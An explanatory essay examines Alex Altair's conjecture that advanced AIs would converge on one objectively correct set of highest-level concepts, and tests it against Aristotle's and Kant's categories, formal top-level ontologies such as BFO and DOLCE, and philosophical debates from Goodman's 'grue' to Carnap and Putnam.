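# Is there one correct set of highest-level concepts that advanced AIs would agree on?

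## What is the claim?

A concept is a way of grouping things or features that a mind uses to think and predict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, so categorisation, inference, memory, learning and decision-making depend on them. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) gives the example that someone who thinks that birds fly combines a concept of birds with a concept of flying, and can use either concept in other thoughts.

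A conceptual hierarchy orders concepts from the specific to the general. For example, a cat is an animal, an animal is an organism, and an organism is a physical object. Each concept in this series covers more things than the one before it and gives less information about any one of them. We can predict that a cat will chase mice. If we know only that it is a physical object, we can still predict that it will not pass through a closed door.

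Near the top, the questions change to whether the cat is entirely physical or also has a mind beyond the physical, whether cats exist for a purpose, and whether it matters if this cat suffers. Matter, mind, purpose, person and value are worldview concepts, which are very general concepts about what kind of place the world is. The top level also includes logical concepts, such as "and", number, and the idea of an object as anything one can pick out and count.

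An ontology is the set of kinds of things that exist according to a mind, theory or database. The ontology of a zoo's database, for example, consists of animals, keepers and enclosures. "Worldview" is an older and looser word. *Scientific Worldview Studies* (Taves and Asprem, 2018) traces it to Immanuel Kant, who coined the German original in 1790, and to Wilhelm Dilthey, who later gave it a theoretical meaning. The psychologist Koltko-Rivera defines a worldview as "a way of describing the universe and life within it", including both what is and what ought to be. His definition appears in Integral Leadership Review's *A Summary of "The Psychology of Worldviews"*.

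The conjecture holds that the most general concepts, those at the top of the hierarchy, have one objectively correct form, that people can find it though most get it wrong, and that sufficiently advanced AIs will all arrive at it. It comes from a few paragraphs that Alex Altair posted on the forum LessWrong, with a warning that they would not be especially easy to understand. Dovetail's *Contributors* page describes Altair as an independent researcher who leads the Dovetail group and works on agent foundations, the theory of what agents are. Altair offered the conjecture as a guess about how the natural abstraction hypothesis will turn out. That hypothesis is that many different minds will learn much the same concepts because some summaries of the world work far better than others.

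### The guess, layer by layer

The lowest level consists of perceptual features, such as the patterns that the first layer of an image-recognition network or the cells of the retina pick up, or, for text, letter frequencies and the breaks between words. Altair expects a fairly straightforward objective set of these features, though the details could vary. This variation is like the choice of axes on a map. Any two directions that aren't parallel can serve as axes, because simple arithmetic converts one set of coordinates into another. Two minds could likewise start from different basic features and lose nothing in translation. Convergence therefore has to mean that different minds end up with either the same concepts or ones that can be translated into each other.

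Altair is less sure about concepts a few levels up. Every vision system may develop curve detectors, but different systems might combine them in different ways.

Altair is again confident about everyday objects. On this view, cats and trees are objective concepts, and good language models will all share the concepts behind many words. Altair's reason is that people and their machines exist in a universe that tends to produce objects, and on a planet whose biosphere is full of moderately complex things.

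The level above objects is specialist detail. Anyone who studies cats for long enough will discover the same facts about how they behave, but a mind can get by without those facts, just as most people know what a waterfall is without knowing fluid dynamics. Minds differ at this level because they have had reason to learn different things, so their differences don't count against the concepts. *Natural Abstractions*, a survey of the hypothesis by Chan, Lang and Jenner, makes a similar allowance with the example of a rotating gear. Systems may select different properties from the same set, with one tracking the gear's speed and another its temperature or mass, but no system tracks the exact thermal motion of one atom inside it.

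Among the highest-level concepts, Altair calls "and", mathematics and the abstract concept of an object "profoundly objective" and says absolutely every competent system will have them. Worldviews seem different, because people who receive very similar data form vastly different ones, each of which is "in some sense a functional local optimum".

The term "local optimum" comes from the mathematics of optimisation. If every possible worldview is a point on a landscape, and its height is how well it works for the person who holds it, then a local optimum is a hilltop. Every small step from it leads down, though there may be a higher hill elsewhere. For example, someone who sees purpose everywhere in nature has concepts of illness, duty and luck that depend on purpose. If that person gives up only purpose, the other concepts stop making sense. Reaching a better worldview, if there is one, would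 mean changing many concepts at once and accepting a worse worldview along the way.

Biology has a parallel case. Kulveit (2026), in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, notes that sharks and dolphins evolved nearly the same body shape from very different ancestors because both face the same physical constraints in water. But that shape depends on having a spine, and squid and octopuses, which also hunt in water but have no spine, evolved an entirely different one. The squid's body is not a failed version of the shark's, and if worldviews are like body plans in this respect, there may be no sense in asking which one is correct.

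Altair raises this possibility and calls it "very tricky" if it also holds for AIs, but guesses that there is "also a basically objective top-level of the conceptual hierarchy". The two thoughts are compatible. A landscape with many hills can still have one highest hill, and a strong enough search might find it even if most people stop on a lower one. But Altair gives no argument that the highest hill is unique. The height of a hill also measures how well a worldview works, which is not obviously the same as whether it is correct.

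### Four claims in one

The guess packs together four claims:

1. A correct top level exists.
2. People can reach it.
3. Most people have not reached it.
4. Sufficiently advanced AIs will converge on it.

The other three claims depend on a correct top level existing, because without one, nobody can get it wrong and no AI can arrive at it. Even if it does exist, each of the three can still be false independently of the others.

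Reachability fails if the correct concepts are too much for a human brain. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a LessWrong post that grew out of a conversation with Altair, illustrates this kind of limit with a tarantula, which could be shown lectures on Bulgarian history and still have no good concept of Bulgaria because it lacks the hardware. Altair's view requires that people not have the same limitation with the correct concepts.

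The claim that most people are wrong does not follow from their disagreement. If worldviews contradict one another, at most one of them is correct, but most people could hold that one. Suppose three worldviews divide a population 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the largest is correct. Then most people are right. Disagreement alone shows that most people are wrong only if no single view has a majority. The claim would also fail if the rival worldviews turned out to be the same concepts in different vocabularies, like the two sets of map coordinates.

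The claim about AIs is that they would agree with one another and that the concepts they agreed on would be correct. They might instead all settle on the same mistaken highest-level concepts because they learned from the same human writing, or they might settle on different ones, as people have. The claim also needs a definition of "sufficiently advanced" that doesn't depend on an AI's worldview, such as one based on how well it predicts or how wide a range of tasks it can do. If every AI that failed to converge counted as not advanced enough, no observation could count against the claim.

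Altair draws two consequences. First, AIs with the correct highest-level concepts may find it hard to communicate with people about them. Second, Altair expects ontological crises for people who define what they care about in terms of a mistaken worldview. An agent faces an ontological crisis when its values refer to things that its improved picture of the world no longer contains. For example, if someone most wants souls to reach heaven, an AI with no souls in its ontology could not carry out that wish as stated.

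Neither consequence requires the AIs to be right. An AI whose highest-level concepts merely differed from a person's would be just as hard to talk to, and the wish about souls would turn out no better. Correctness matters to whether the person or the AI has a reason to change concepts.

### Concepts or beliefs?

Having a concept is different from holding a belief that uses it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant view in cognitive science is that beliefs are made up of concepts. The concepts DAVE, CATHY and TALLER can form the belief that Dave is taller than Cathy or, rearranged, the belief that Cathy is taller than Dave. Some philosophers think shared concepts lie entirely outside the head. *Concepts* (Rey 1998) explains that people arguably have the concept of water through their dealings with H2O and their deference to experts about what it is. If so, a medieval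 farmer and a modern chemist could share the concept while agreeing on almost nothing about what water is made of.

On either view, an atheist must have the concept "soul" to deny that souls exist. Believers and atheists can therefore share a concept and still disagree about the world, so it matters a good deal whether Altair means agreement on concepts or agreement about the world.

Research on worldviews mostly concerns beliefs. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) defines worldviews as beliefs about what reality is and how it works. It uses "belief" in a thin sense, where a model believes something to the extent that treating the model as a believer helps explain and predict its behaviour. One of the paper's surveys has 42 multiple-choice questions on topics such as deity, the cosmos and the purpose of life. A model needs some concept of a deity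 to answer a question about deity sensibly, so a survey like this presupposes the concepts and measures how the model uses them.

Altair writes about concepts, but "get it wrong" is a phrase that fits beliefs, since a grouping by itself is neither true nor false. The guess makes most sense as a claim about ontology, that is, about which concepts an AI relies on in its own account of the world. Having souls in one's ontology means counting them among the kinds of thing that exist, which is more than understanding the word. An advanced AI trained on human writing will certainly have a concept of the soul, since it could hardly predict a sermon without one, but it need not count souls among the things that exist. The concepts an AI does rely on can be mistaken in at least two ways: nothing in the world may correspond to them, or they may group together things that have little in common. The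 distinction between understanding a concept and relying on it hardly matters for "and", because everyone who understands "and" also uses it.

On this reading, two AIs agree about "purpose" only if they give it the same role, or both give it none, when they explain why something happened. The fact that both understand the concept is very little evidence that they agree.

### What "objective" could mean

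The word "objective" has at least three meanings here. It can mean that the world fixes which concepts are correct, whatever anyone thinks, that all capable minds agree on the concepts, or that the concepts are the best ones for prediction. Altair emphasizes agreement when calling mathematics objective and adding that every competent system will have it. But the claim that most people get the top level wrong relies on the first meaning, because it requires a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on what people think.

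*Convergence of abstractions*, an early page of Dovetail's research wiki (written by Altair, according to *About this wiki*), explains "objective" as determined by the environment. It also notes that people share the concept "cat" but disagree about how "freedom" applies to a given situation, and asks whether someone is making an error in such disagreements or the parties just have different goals. If the answer is always different goals, there is no correct set of highest-level concepts.

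The world could determine which concepts are right without every mind adopting them. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of general relativity, which may be the objectively correct way to think about gravity. An agent might still never believe the theory because it has no interest in gravity, finds the mathematics too hard, or has goals for which Newton's mechanics is good enough.

AIs could also agree for reasons other than the structure of the world. DelRivo (2024), in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts*, thinks it is partly right that learning a human language just is learning the ontology built into it. AIs could then share people's highest-level concepts because they had learned from people's books, and their agreement would not be evidence that those concepts were correct. Kulveit makes the more general point that similar systems may converge because of the structure of the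 world or because the learners were under similar pressures, and convergence alone does not show which. Agreement is evidence of objectivity to the extent that the minds reached it independently.

How useful a concept is depends on what it is used for. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes an imaginary game on a grid of 36 black and white squares. One program scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another, otherwise identical program scores points for a white rim and a black centre. Both programs have to be short, so neither can list every square. The first would probably group the squares into top and bottom and the second into rim and middle, and nothing in the grid makes either grouping the correct one. Prediction is a less arbitrary standard than scoring points, but it also depends on what is being predicted. For an AI that forecasts what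 a congregation will do on Sunday, "soul" may be among the most useful concepts, whether or not souls exist.

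## Have people's systems of highest categories agreed?

Philosophers have been trying to write down the highest-level concepts, usually called "categories", for more than two thousand years, and computer scientists for about forty. If there is one correct set and people can find it, the most careful attempts should resemble one another.

### Aristotle's ten and Kant's twelve

Aristotle's *Categories* lists ten categories: substance, quantity, quality, relation, place, time, position, having, doing and being affected. Each answers a different question about, say, Socrates. He is a human being (substance), five feet tall (quantity), pale (quality) and older than Plato (relation). He is in the marketplace (place) at noon (time), sitting (position) with his shoes on (having), cutting bread (doing) and getting warm in the sun (being affected). Substance comes first because the rest depend on it,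 as paleness depends on there being something pale.

Nothing stands above the ten. "Being" is the obvious candidate, since whatever falls under any category is something that is. But Aristotle argues in the *Metaphysics* that being is not a genus, a kind that divides into narrower kinds:

1. A genus divides into species by means of differences. Adding "rational" to "animal" gives the species human.
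2. The genus is not true of the difference taken by itself. Rationality is not an animal. If it were, "rational animal" would mention animal twice.
3. Being is true of everything, including every difference, because a difference that was nothing at all could not distinguish anything.
4. So being has no differences of the sort that a genus needs, and it is not a genus.

If the argument works, there is no single highest kind. Each category is the top of its own tree.

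Many later systems still have a single top category. Sowa's *Top-Level Categories* puts everything under one universal type, Entity, and defines the other types by adding differences to it, which Aristotle ruled out. Modern logic can avoid step 3 by treating "is physical" as a predicate, something we say of things, without counting it among the things. But calling something an Entity then gives no information about it. Since Aristotle denied that being was an informative kind, he and Sowa disagree less than it seems.

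Immanuel Kant complained in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that Aristotle had collected categories as he came across them, with no principle to show that the list was complete. Kant's own principle was that understanding something means making judgements about it, so the basic concepts must correspond to the basic forms of judgement. He adapted twelve forms from the logic of his day and matched a category to each.

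| Group | Forms of judgement | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | universal, particular, singular | unity, plurality, totality |
| Quality | affirmative, negative, infinite | reality, negation, limitation |
| Relation | categorical, hypothetical, disjunctive | substance and property, cause and effect, reciprocal action |
| Modality | problematic, assertoric, apodictic | possibility, existence, necessity |

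For example, "if the sun shines, the stone gets warm" is a hypothetical judgement. When we think of the sunshine and the warmth themselves as connected in this if-then way, we think of the sunshine as the cause of the warmth. "The stone is warm" is a categorical judgement, and it corresponds to thinking of the stone as a substance that has a property.

Aristotle's and Kant's lists overlap only partly. Both include substance. Aristotle's quantity, quality and relation reappear as headings for groups of Kant's categories. Kant removed place and time because he regarded them as forms of perception, not concepts of the understanding. He also treated doing and being affected as derived from cause. His list includes possibility and necessity, which are not among Aristotle's ten.

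Aristotle and Kant were also classifying different things. Aristotle starts from single expressions such as "white" or "runs" and sorts what they signify, and commentators have argued since antiquity about whether his list is of things or of words. The linguist Émile Benveniste argued in 1958 that the list follows Greek grammar, with "doing" and "being affected" matching active and passive verbs. Kant was classifying thought, and he held that any mind that thinks by judging, human or not, must use his categories, which do not describe things as they are in themselves. On that view, advanced AIs that think by judging would all share the same highest categories, but those categories would come from how they think rather than from the world.

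Kant's derivation depends on the soundness of the logic behind it. In 1879 Gottlob Frege published a new logic, from which the logic in use today developed. In Frege's logic, "all cats are animals" becomes "for anything, if it is a cat, it is an animal", which makes a categorical judgement a kind of if-then judgement. Kant derived substance from the categorical form and cause from the if-then form, so the division between them is no longer where he thought it was.

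### Categories for computers

A top-level ontology is a list of very general categories, usually in a formal language, that lets databases built by different people exchange data. The Construction Innovation Hub's *A survey of Top-Level Ontologies* (2020) gives the example of two building-trade classifications, one with a code for "Timber sourcing" and the other with a code for "Timber procurement". Before a program can merge the classifications, somebody has to decide whether the two codes refer to the same thing, and it helps to have already decided what kinds of things exist.

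Cyc, which began in 1984, is an attempt to write down the concepts and rules of common sense so that a program can reason with them. The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO) followed in 2000, combining several freely available ontologies. Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) dates from 2002. According to *Capabilities* (2024), about 600 open-source projects use it, and the US Department of Defense and intelligence agencies adopted it as a baseline standard in January 2024. The Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering (DOLCE) also dates from the early 2000s.

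These systems differ in their highest-level divisions. SUMO divides everything into the physical and the abstract. BFO divides everything into continuants, which last through time as a cat does, and occurrents, which unfold in time as a cat's life does. DOLCE has much the same two categories under other names, but adds qualities and abstract entities at the same level. Sowa combines three distinctions: independent, relative or mediating; physical or abstract; and continuant or occurrent. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 central categories. Kant also had twelve categories, but they don't include purpose, which is one of Sowa's.

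The international standard ISO/IEC 21838 allows for more than one top-level ontology. Its first part sets requirements for any such ontology, such as non-circular definitions and coverage of subjects from space and time to money and minds. Further parts describe three quite different ontologies, BFO, DOLCE and TUpper, as meeting these requirements. The scope statement for the BFO part, which BSI publishes, presents BFO as a resource for exchanging information between unlike systems, and DOLCE and TUpper can also be used for this.

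### What they disagree about

One disagreement is about how things persist through time. In BFO and DOLCE, a cat is wholly present at every moment of its life. *gUFO* (2026) classes these two systems as three-dimensional, along with the Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO), of which gUFO is a lighter version. In a four-dimensional system such as the Business Objects Reference Ontology (BORO), a cat extends through time as well as space. The cat yesterday and the cat today are different parts of the whole cat, just as a road has different parts in different towns.

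The Construction Innovation Hub illustrates the choice with a glacier, which is a solid object from day to day but flows like a river over centuries. On a common three-dimensional view, there are two things, an object and a flow, while on the four-dimensional view there is one thing that we can look at on two timescales.

The builders also disagree about what they are describing. *Basic Formal Ontology* (Otte, Beverley and Ruttenberg, 2021) says that BFO represents reality, not merely language or concepts, and that its builders will revise ontologies as science changes. *DOLCE* (Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues, 2023) aims at a common-sense view of the world and says that language, human cognition and social practices influence its categories.

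BFO does not let a database describe types in their own right, and *gUFO* attributes this omission to BFO's realism. This matters in practice when, for example, a car maker wants to record that a model went on sale in 1908, which is a fact about the model and not about any one car.

### A vase, before and after

Philosophers have long asked whether a statue or vase and the clay it is made of are one thing or two. Suppose a potter shapes a lump of clay into a vase on Monday, replaces one of its handles on Wednesday, and drops the vase on Friday.

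In DOLCE, a vase and the clay it is made of are two physical things that share the same place from Monday to Friday. They cannot be identical, because the clay is older and survives the fall that destroys the vase on Friday, and only the vase needed a potter to exist. DOLCE connects them by a relation called constitution, in which the clay constitutes the vase at a given time and never the reverse. On Wednesday a different amount of clay comes to constitute the vase, but it remains the same vase. This example follows Borgo and colleagues' model of a wooden table that gets a new leg before someone demolishes it.

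BFO has no constitution relation. When Otte and colleagues' treatment of the same table is applied to the vase, there is a single portion of clay throughout. On Monday it acquires a function, such as holding water, and having that function makes it a vase. On Wednesday it loses one part and gains another but is still the same portion. On Friday the fall ends its function. The portion of clay goes on existing but stops being a vase, much as someone who resigns stops being a teacher.

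The two accounts therefore differ over both how many things are on the shelf and whether the clay on Thursday is the same clay as on Tuesday. But no camera could record the difference, and the counts are closer than they look because BFO treats the function as an entity too, though not a material one. DOLCE's vase and BFO's function both begin on Monday and end on Friday.

Neither system fully determines the answer. DOLCE also allows a modeller to treat "vase" as a role that some object plays for a while. Toyoshima, Barton and colleagues (2024), in *The Interconnection Between Artifacts and Realizables Entities*, describe three views of what happens when clay is made into a pot: the clay continues to exist and becomes the pot, the clay ceases to exist and a pot replaces it, or the clay continues to exist alongside a new, distinct pot. They assume the first, partly because it makes their analysis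 within BFO easier to explain.

### What the surveys found

The Construction Innovation Hub compared 37 top-level ontologies and related data models as groundwork for a British project to link digital models of buildings and infrastructure. Most of them are built on three relations: part to whole, instance to type, and narrower type to broader type. All the systems with serious philosophical commitments also separate individuals, such as this cat, from types, such as cat. The survey otherwise found a very wide range of structures, and the choices behind them were explicit in only a few systems.

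The philosophical choices tend to go together. BFO draws many distinctions, such as those between things and their properties, objects and their locations, and material and immaterial things. The defence ontology IDEAS draws none of these and has a single basic kind, a four-dimensional extent. Most systems with strong commitments are close to one or the other, because each choice makes the others more attractive. For example, if things extend through time, the vase (ignoring its new handle) can simply be the clay between Monday and Friday, so the system needs no constitution relation. These two combinations of choices look like two of Altair's local optima, and nothing in the survey shows that one is higher than the other.

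Every system in the survey that takes an explicit side treats past, present and future things as equally real, although philosophers dispute this. According to the survey, the agreement is understandable because a database that had to keep moving its records from future to present to past would need a lot of extra processing. That is a good reason to design a database this way, but it is weak evidence that past and future things are as real as present ones.

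*Foundational ontologies in action* introduces a journal issue in which seven teams modelled the same everyday cases, including a flower that is red in summer and brown in autumn. Six of the seven systems treat qualities such as colour as entities. Five give this flower its own colour, distinct from any other flower's even if the shades match. The systems differ more on what "red" refers to, which is a universal in BFO, a region in a space of colours in DOLCE, and a class in UFO.

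The systems even differ over abstract things, such as numbers. DOLCE has a category for them and BFO does not. The builders of both systems share the concept of number, but this has not led them to agree on whether an ontology should include numbers.

The systems that agree were largely not developed independently, so the 37 entries in the survey provide far fewer than 37 independent pieces of evidence. *Foundational ontologies in action* describes Aristotle as an enduring influence and notes that most modern systems follow him in treating objects as more basic than events. UFO descends partly from DOLCE, and BORO influenced IDEAS and several other four-dimensional systems.

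We also learn little from them about worldview concepts. BFO deliberately leaves out terms specific to fields such as psychology, so its 38 classes do not include mind, person or value. DOLCE does separate agents from other physical objects, and Sowa has a place for purpose, but having a category for purposes does not settle whether nature has a purpose. The makers of gist, an ontology for businesses, chose to avoid abstract philosophical starting points. According to the Construction Innovation Hub's survey, they began with classes such as Person, Organization and Document because most people could agree on those. This fits with Altair being more confident about everyday concepts than about worldviews.

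### Abandoned, or translatable?

The philosopher Barry Smith, who led the development of BFO, wrote in 2004 that the project of building one top-level ontology "has largely been abandoned". Schuman (2016) shared the remark with a forum for ontology builders in *Wikipedia on upper ontology*. Smith meant a single system that would be both substantial and readily adopted by many different communities, so his judgement was about adoption, not truth. BFO's later success suggests he was somewhat too pessimistic. But when a defence department requires its staff to use one system, their agreement isn't evidence that the system is correct.

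Patrick Cassidy replied in Schuman's thread that the systems need not be identical if programs can translate between them through a common foundation. For example, SUMO had no class of mothers, but it had a relation that connects a woman to her child. A program can define a mother as anyone who has that relation to somebody, without losing any information. If every difference were like this one, the systems would not conflict.

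The vase is a harder test of translation between DOLCE and BFO. "The vase exists" in DOLCE translates well enough into "the clay has its vase function" in BFO. Replacing a handle is more awkward to translate, because the amount of clay becomes a different entity in DOLCE, while the portion of clay remains the same entity in BFO. A translator would have to construct a BFO counterpart for DOLCE's amount, perhaps as a collection of particular grains. LOA, the Italian laboratory behind DOLCE, lists a 2025 paper by Masolo, Compagno and Borgo that builds formal mappings between the two systems. Only a complete mapping in both directions would show that the systems differ just in vocabulary, because a partial one could leave something that can be expressed in one system but not the other.

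### Errors, conventions or purposes?

Some systems differ because they have different purposes. If one team describes how people ordinarily think and another describes what science finds, both can succeed. But purpose does not explain why BFO and BORO disagree, because both are meant to describe reality.

The choice about the vase looks more like a convention. The two accounts predict the same observations, and modellers choose between them partly for convenience. Some philosophers would still say one account is correct, and whether such choices can have right answers is itself disputed.

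Some past views were also wrong, or at least were undermined by later knowledge. Frege's logic undercut Kant's table of categories, and Einstein and Minkowski undercut the old assumption that space and time are independent. BFO now includes space, time and spacetime, and the Construction Innovation Hub points out that BFO's users must keep the three consistent. Relativity gives the four-dimensional side an argument from outside philosophy, though it does not prove that cats have temporal parts. In these cases people improved their highest concepts because logic and physics had advanced. No comparable advance has helped settle whether objects or processes are more basic, a question that goes back to Heraclitus and Aristotle.

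## Can one set of categories be objectively correct?

On DOLCE's account, there are two material things on the potter's shelf, while on BFO's there is one, and no observation favours either. Philosophers disagree about whether one account can still be correct in cases like this. Realists think the world has divisions of its own, so one description can match them better than another even when both fit every observation. Plato compared dividing the world along these lines to carving an animal at its joints, and philosophers still use the phrase. Others think people choose their categories, and that a choice can be more or less useful but not correct.

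### Green and grue

The standard example is "grue", a colour word that Nelson Goodman invented in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Its definition uses a future time t, such as the start of 2050. A thing is grue if and only if either it is green and someone examines it before t, or it is blue and nobody examines it before t.

Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one of them is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well. But the first implies that an emerald first dug up in 2060 will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue. Nobody expects it to be blue, but it is difficult to explain why.

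Goodman pointed out that whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that "grue" is contrived. Let "bleen" be the same as "grue" with the two colours swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define a green thing as one that is grue and examined before 2050, or bleen and not examined before 2050. Goodman's own reason for preferring "green" was that people have used it in many successful predictions and have never used "grue" in any. That is a fact about people's habits, so it doesn't support the idea that green things belong together whatever anyone thinks.

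The psychologist and philosopher Peter Gärdenfors has proposed a geometric test for natural concepts. He represents colours as points in a space, with similar colours close together. The green region is convex, which means that any colour between two greens is also green. If we add time as a further dimension, the region for "grue" breaks in two at t, so it fails the test. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, object that the space comes from people's judgements of similarity, so the test picks out concepts that suit human minds. The test also doesn't separate real kinds from fictional ones, since the region for "unicorn" could be as convex as the region for "horse".

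### Sixteen ways to group four stones

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that counting shared features can't explain why green things seem more alike than grue things. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by that count the ugly duckling is exactly as similar to an ordinary duckling as two ordinary ducklings are to each other.

Take four stones:

- A is green, and someone examines it before 2050.
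- B is green, and nobody examines it before 2050.
- C is blue, and someone examines it before 2050.
- D is blue, and nobody examines it before 2050.

Each stone can be either in or out of a grouping, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible groupings, counting the one with no stones and the one with all four. Of these, 2 × 2 = 4 include both A and B, because C and D can each still be in or out. Every other pair is also included in four groupings.

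| Groupings that A and B share | Groupings that A and D share |
|---|---|
| A, B (green) | A, D (grue) |
| A, B, C (green or examined) | A, C, D (blue or examined) |
| A, B, D (green or not examined) | A, B, D (green or not examined) |
| all four | all four |

The two green stones share four groupings, and so do the two grue stones. With n things there are 2ⁿ groupings, and any two things share 2ⁿ⁻² of them. Among ten things, any two share 256 of the 1,024 groupings.

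We can say that A is more like B than like D only if we have already given some groupings more weight than others. If "green" counts for 10 and every other grouping counts for 1, then A and B score 13 while A and D score 4. If "grue" counts for 10 instead, the scores are reversed.

The weighting could come from the structure of the world, from somebody's purposes, or from the advantage of short descriptions. The theorem does not show that it is arbitrary, or that it has to come from whoever does the grouping. It also does not show that no two things are really more alike than any others. If we are sure that two green stones are more alike than a green one and a blue one, the theorem gives us a reason to reject the assumption that all sixteen groupings count equally.

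### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, starts from much the same observation and draws a realist conclusion. He counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous, so properties "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well." Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties and fail to share infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or nothing alike.

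Lewis therefore proposes that a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties help determine what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. Being metallic may not be perfectly natural, but it is far more natural than being golden or wooden, because closely related, more basic properties underlie it.

Lewis considers several accounts of what makes a property natural. One relies on D. M. Armstrong's universals, which are entities wholly present in each thing that has them, so that two things with the same universal literally have something in common. It might also be a basic fact that some classes are natural, or resemblance might be basic and naturalness defined from it. Lewis doesn't choose between these accounts and insists only that a theory of properties must somehow distinguish natural properties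 from the rest.

Lewis's main reason for distinguishing natural properties from others is how much the distinction can explain. For example, he defines the laws of nature as the axioms of whichever true theory best combines simplicity with information. If a theory could use any vocabulary, we could invent a predicate F that applies to everything in a universe where our complete physics is true, and to nothing in any other universe. "Everything is F" would then be as simple as a theory can be, and it would imply all of physics. To rule this out, Lewis requires the axioms to use words for natural properties.

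This argument depends on the need for natural properties, and some philosophers think they can do without them. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* offers a systematic way to modify Lewis's accounts so that they don't depend on perfectly natural properties. Scholz and Vosgerau describe another proposal, which starts from the basic vocabulary of each science and looks for the best system in that vocabulary. Biology and physics could then each have their own laws. The world would still limit the choice of vocabulary, because a vocabulary that matched nothing in it would never produce a good system.

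Even if some properties are natural, there may be more than one right way to classify things. For example, an echidna is a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, and biologists use all three categories. According to Scholz and Vosgerau, most contemporary realists accept some form of pluralism about how to organise the natural world.

### True descriptions that divide the world wrongly

Theodore Sider's *Ontological Realism* (2009) argues that inquiry has a goal beyond truth, an idea he developed in his book *Writing the Book of the World* (2011). In his variant of the "grue" example, green things are grue and blue things are "bleen" before time t, while from t onward blue things are grue and green things are bleen. If t is the start of 2050, a lawn that stays green all night changes from grue to bleen at midnight. A newspaper could truthfully report the change, although nothing has happened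 to the lawn.

Sider also imagines a universe completely filled with matter, red on one side of a plane and blue on the other. We could draw another plane through it at any angle and introduce words for its two sides. Everything we then said about where things lie could be true, but if we never mentioned the boundary between red and blue, we would miss the one division the universe actually has. In Sider's view, people who think in such terms have failed as inquirers.

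Someone who rejects objective structure can answer that "red" and "green" are just more convenient for creatures like us. Sider finds this unbelievable because, without objective structure, electrons would belong together no more than a mix of electrons, buildings, dinner jackets and dogs, and the world would be a shapeless blob. This argument relies mainly on the alternative being hard to believe, so it won't persuade a determined sceptic.

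Sider's argument from physics is better. Most people think that physicists discovered something about the world when they found that spacetime is curved, but nobody thinks that metres describe the world more correctly than feet. Hans Reichenbach held that the choice between flat and curved spacetime is a convention too, because we could always describe spacetime as flat if we also assumed forces that distort every ruler and clock in the right way. Everyone therefore has to draw a line between real structure and convention, and Sider thinks the disagreement is about where to draw it.

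Sider includes logic in the world's real structure. He thinks "there is" (the existential quantifier) can match that structure just as "electron" can. His rule is to believe in as much structure as our best theories need, and every serious theory in physics, mathematics or everyday life has to use "there is". He calls the argument "by no means conclusive".

But not everything we talk about has to correspond to a joint. In Sider's example, if beauty is a projection of our standards, then a society with quite different aesthetic concepts would carve the world no worse than we do. A mountain could still be beautiful even if nobody saw it. He lists morality, laws of nature and the passage of time among the things metaphysicians have to investigate in this way.

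### Questions inside and outside a framework

Rudolf Carnap thought that the search for a correct set of categories rests on a confusion between two kinds of question. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), he says that talking about a new kind of entity requires a linguistic framework, a set of rules for forming and testing sentences about them. Internal questions arise within a framework. For example, we can find out whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk by looking, and whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred by calculating. External questions are about the framework as a whole, such as whether the world of physical things is real or whether numbers really exist.

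"Are there numbers?" is easy to answer as an internal question, because five is a number. Philosophers who have argued about it for centuries are evidently asking something else. But for Carnap, calling something real means that it has a place in the system, as King Arthur would have if we found good evidence that he lived. Asking whether the system itself is real would then mean asking whether it has a place in itself, which makes no sense. Carnap also couldn't think of any evidence that both believers and disbelievers in numbers would accept as relevant.

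The remaining question, whether to use the framework, is practical. Its answer is a matter of degree and can't be true or false. Physicists, for example, give positions as real numbers, although every measurement yields a rational number, a ratio of two whole numbers. Using only rational numbers would never contradict a measurement, but physicists would lose ordinary geometry, in which the diagonal of a square with sides of 1 is √2, which is not rational. Experience can also affect the choice. Carnap says that if balls really did escape from sealed boxes at séances, it might be advisable to adopt a fourth dimension of space.

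W. V. Quine denied any sharp boundary between choosing a language and accepting a claim about the world. The history of physics gives his view some support. When physicists adopted curved spacetime, they took on new ways of speaking and new beliefs together, and it is hard to say which part was only a choice of language.

Realists and Carnap can agree that some frameworks work much better than others. Realists say that talk about physical things succeeds because there are physical things. Carnap rejects that inference and says the success only makes it advisable to keep talking that way. He is right that usefulness isn't truth, but he doesn't explain why some frameworks are so much more useful than others. If we choose to predict with "grue", for example, and an emerald in 2060 turns out green, our prediction will be wrong because of what emeralds are like.

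### Three objects or seven?

Hilary Putnam made the case against a single correct set of categories with an example so simple that no ignorance of the facts could be to blame. Imagine a world that contains just three individuals, a, b and c. How many objects are there? One person says three. Another thinks that any individuals together make up a further object, their sum, and counts seven:

a, b, c, a+b, a+c, b+c, a+b+c

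The total is seven because there are 2³ − 1 ways to choose one or more of a, b and c. Both people know everything about these three. Putnam concluded that the notions of object and existence have "a multitude of different uses rather than one absolute 'meaning'" (quoted in Rossberg 2008). In his view, there is no further fact about which count is correct.

Putnam thought it did not help to reply that there is one world, like a sheet of dough, which the two people cut up differently. To say how many objects the dough contains before anyone cuts it, we have to adopt one of the two ways of counting.

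The disagreement doesn't depend on special words like "table" or even "object". Sider considers a world with just two indivisible particles and the sentence

∃x∃y∃z (x ≠ y & x ≠ z & y ≠ z),

which means that there are at least three things. Someone who accepts sums will agree, because the two particles make a third thing, and someone who rejects them won't. Since the sentence contains only logical words, and the two sides presumably agree about "and" and "not the same as", any difference in meaning has to be in "there is".

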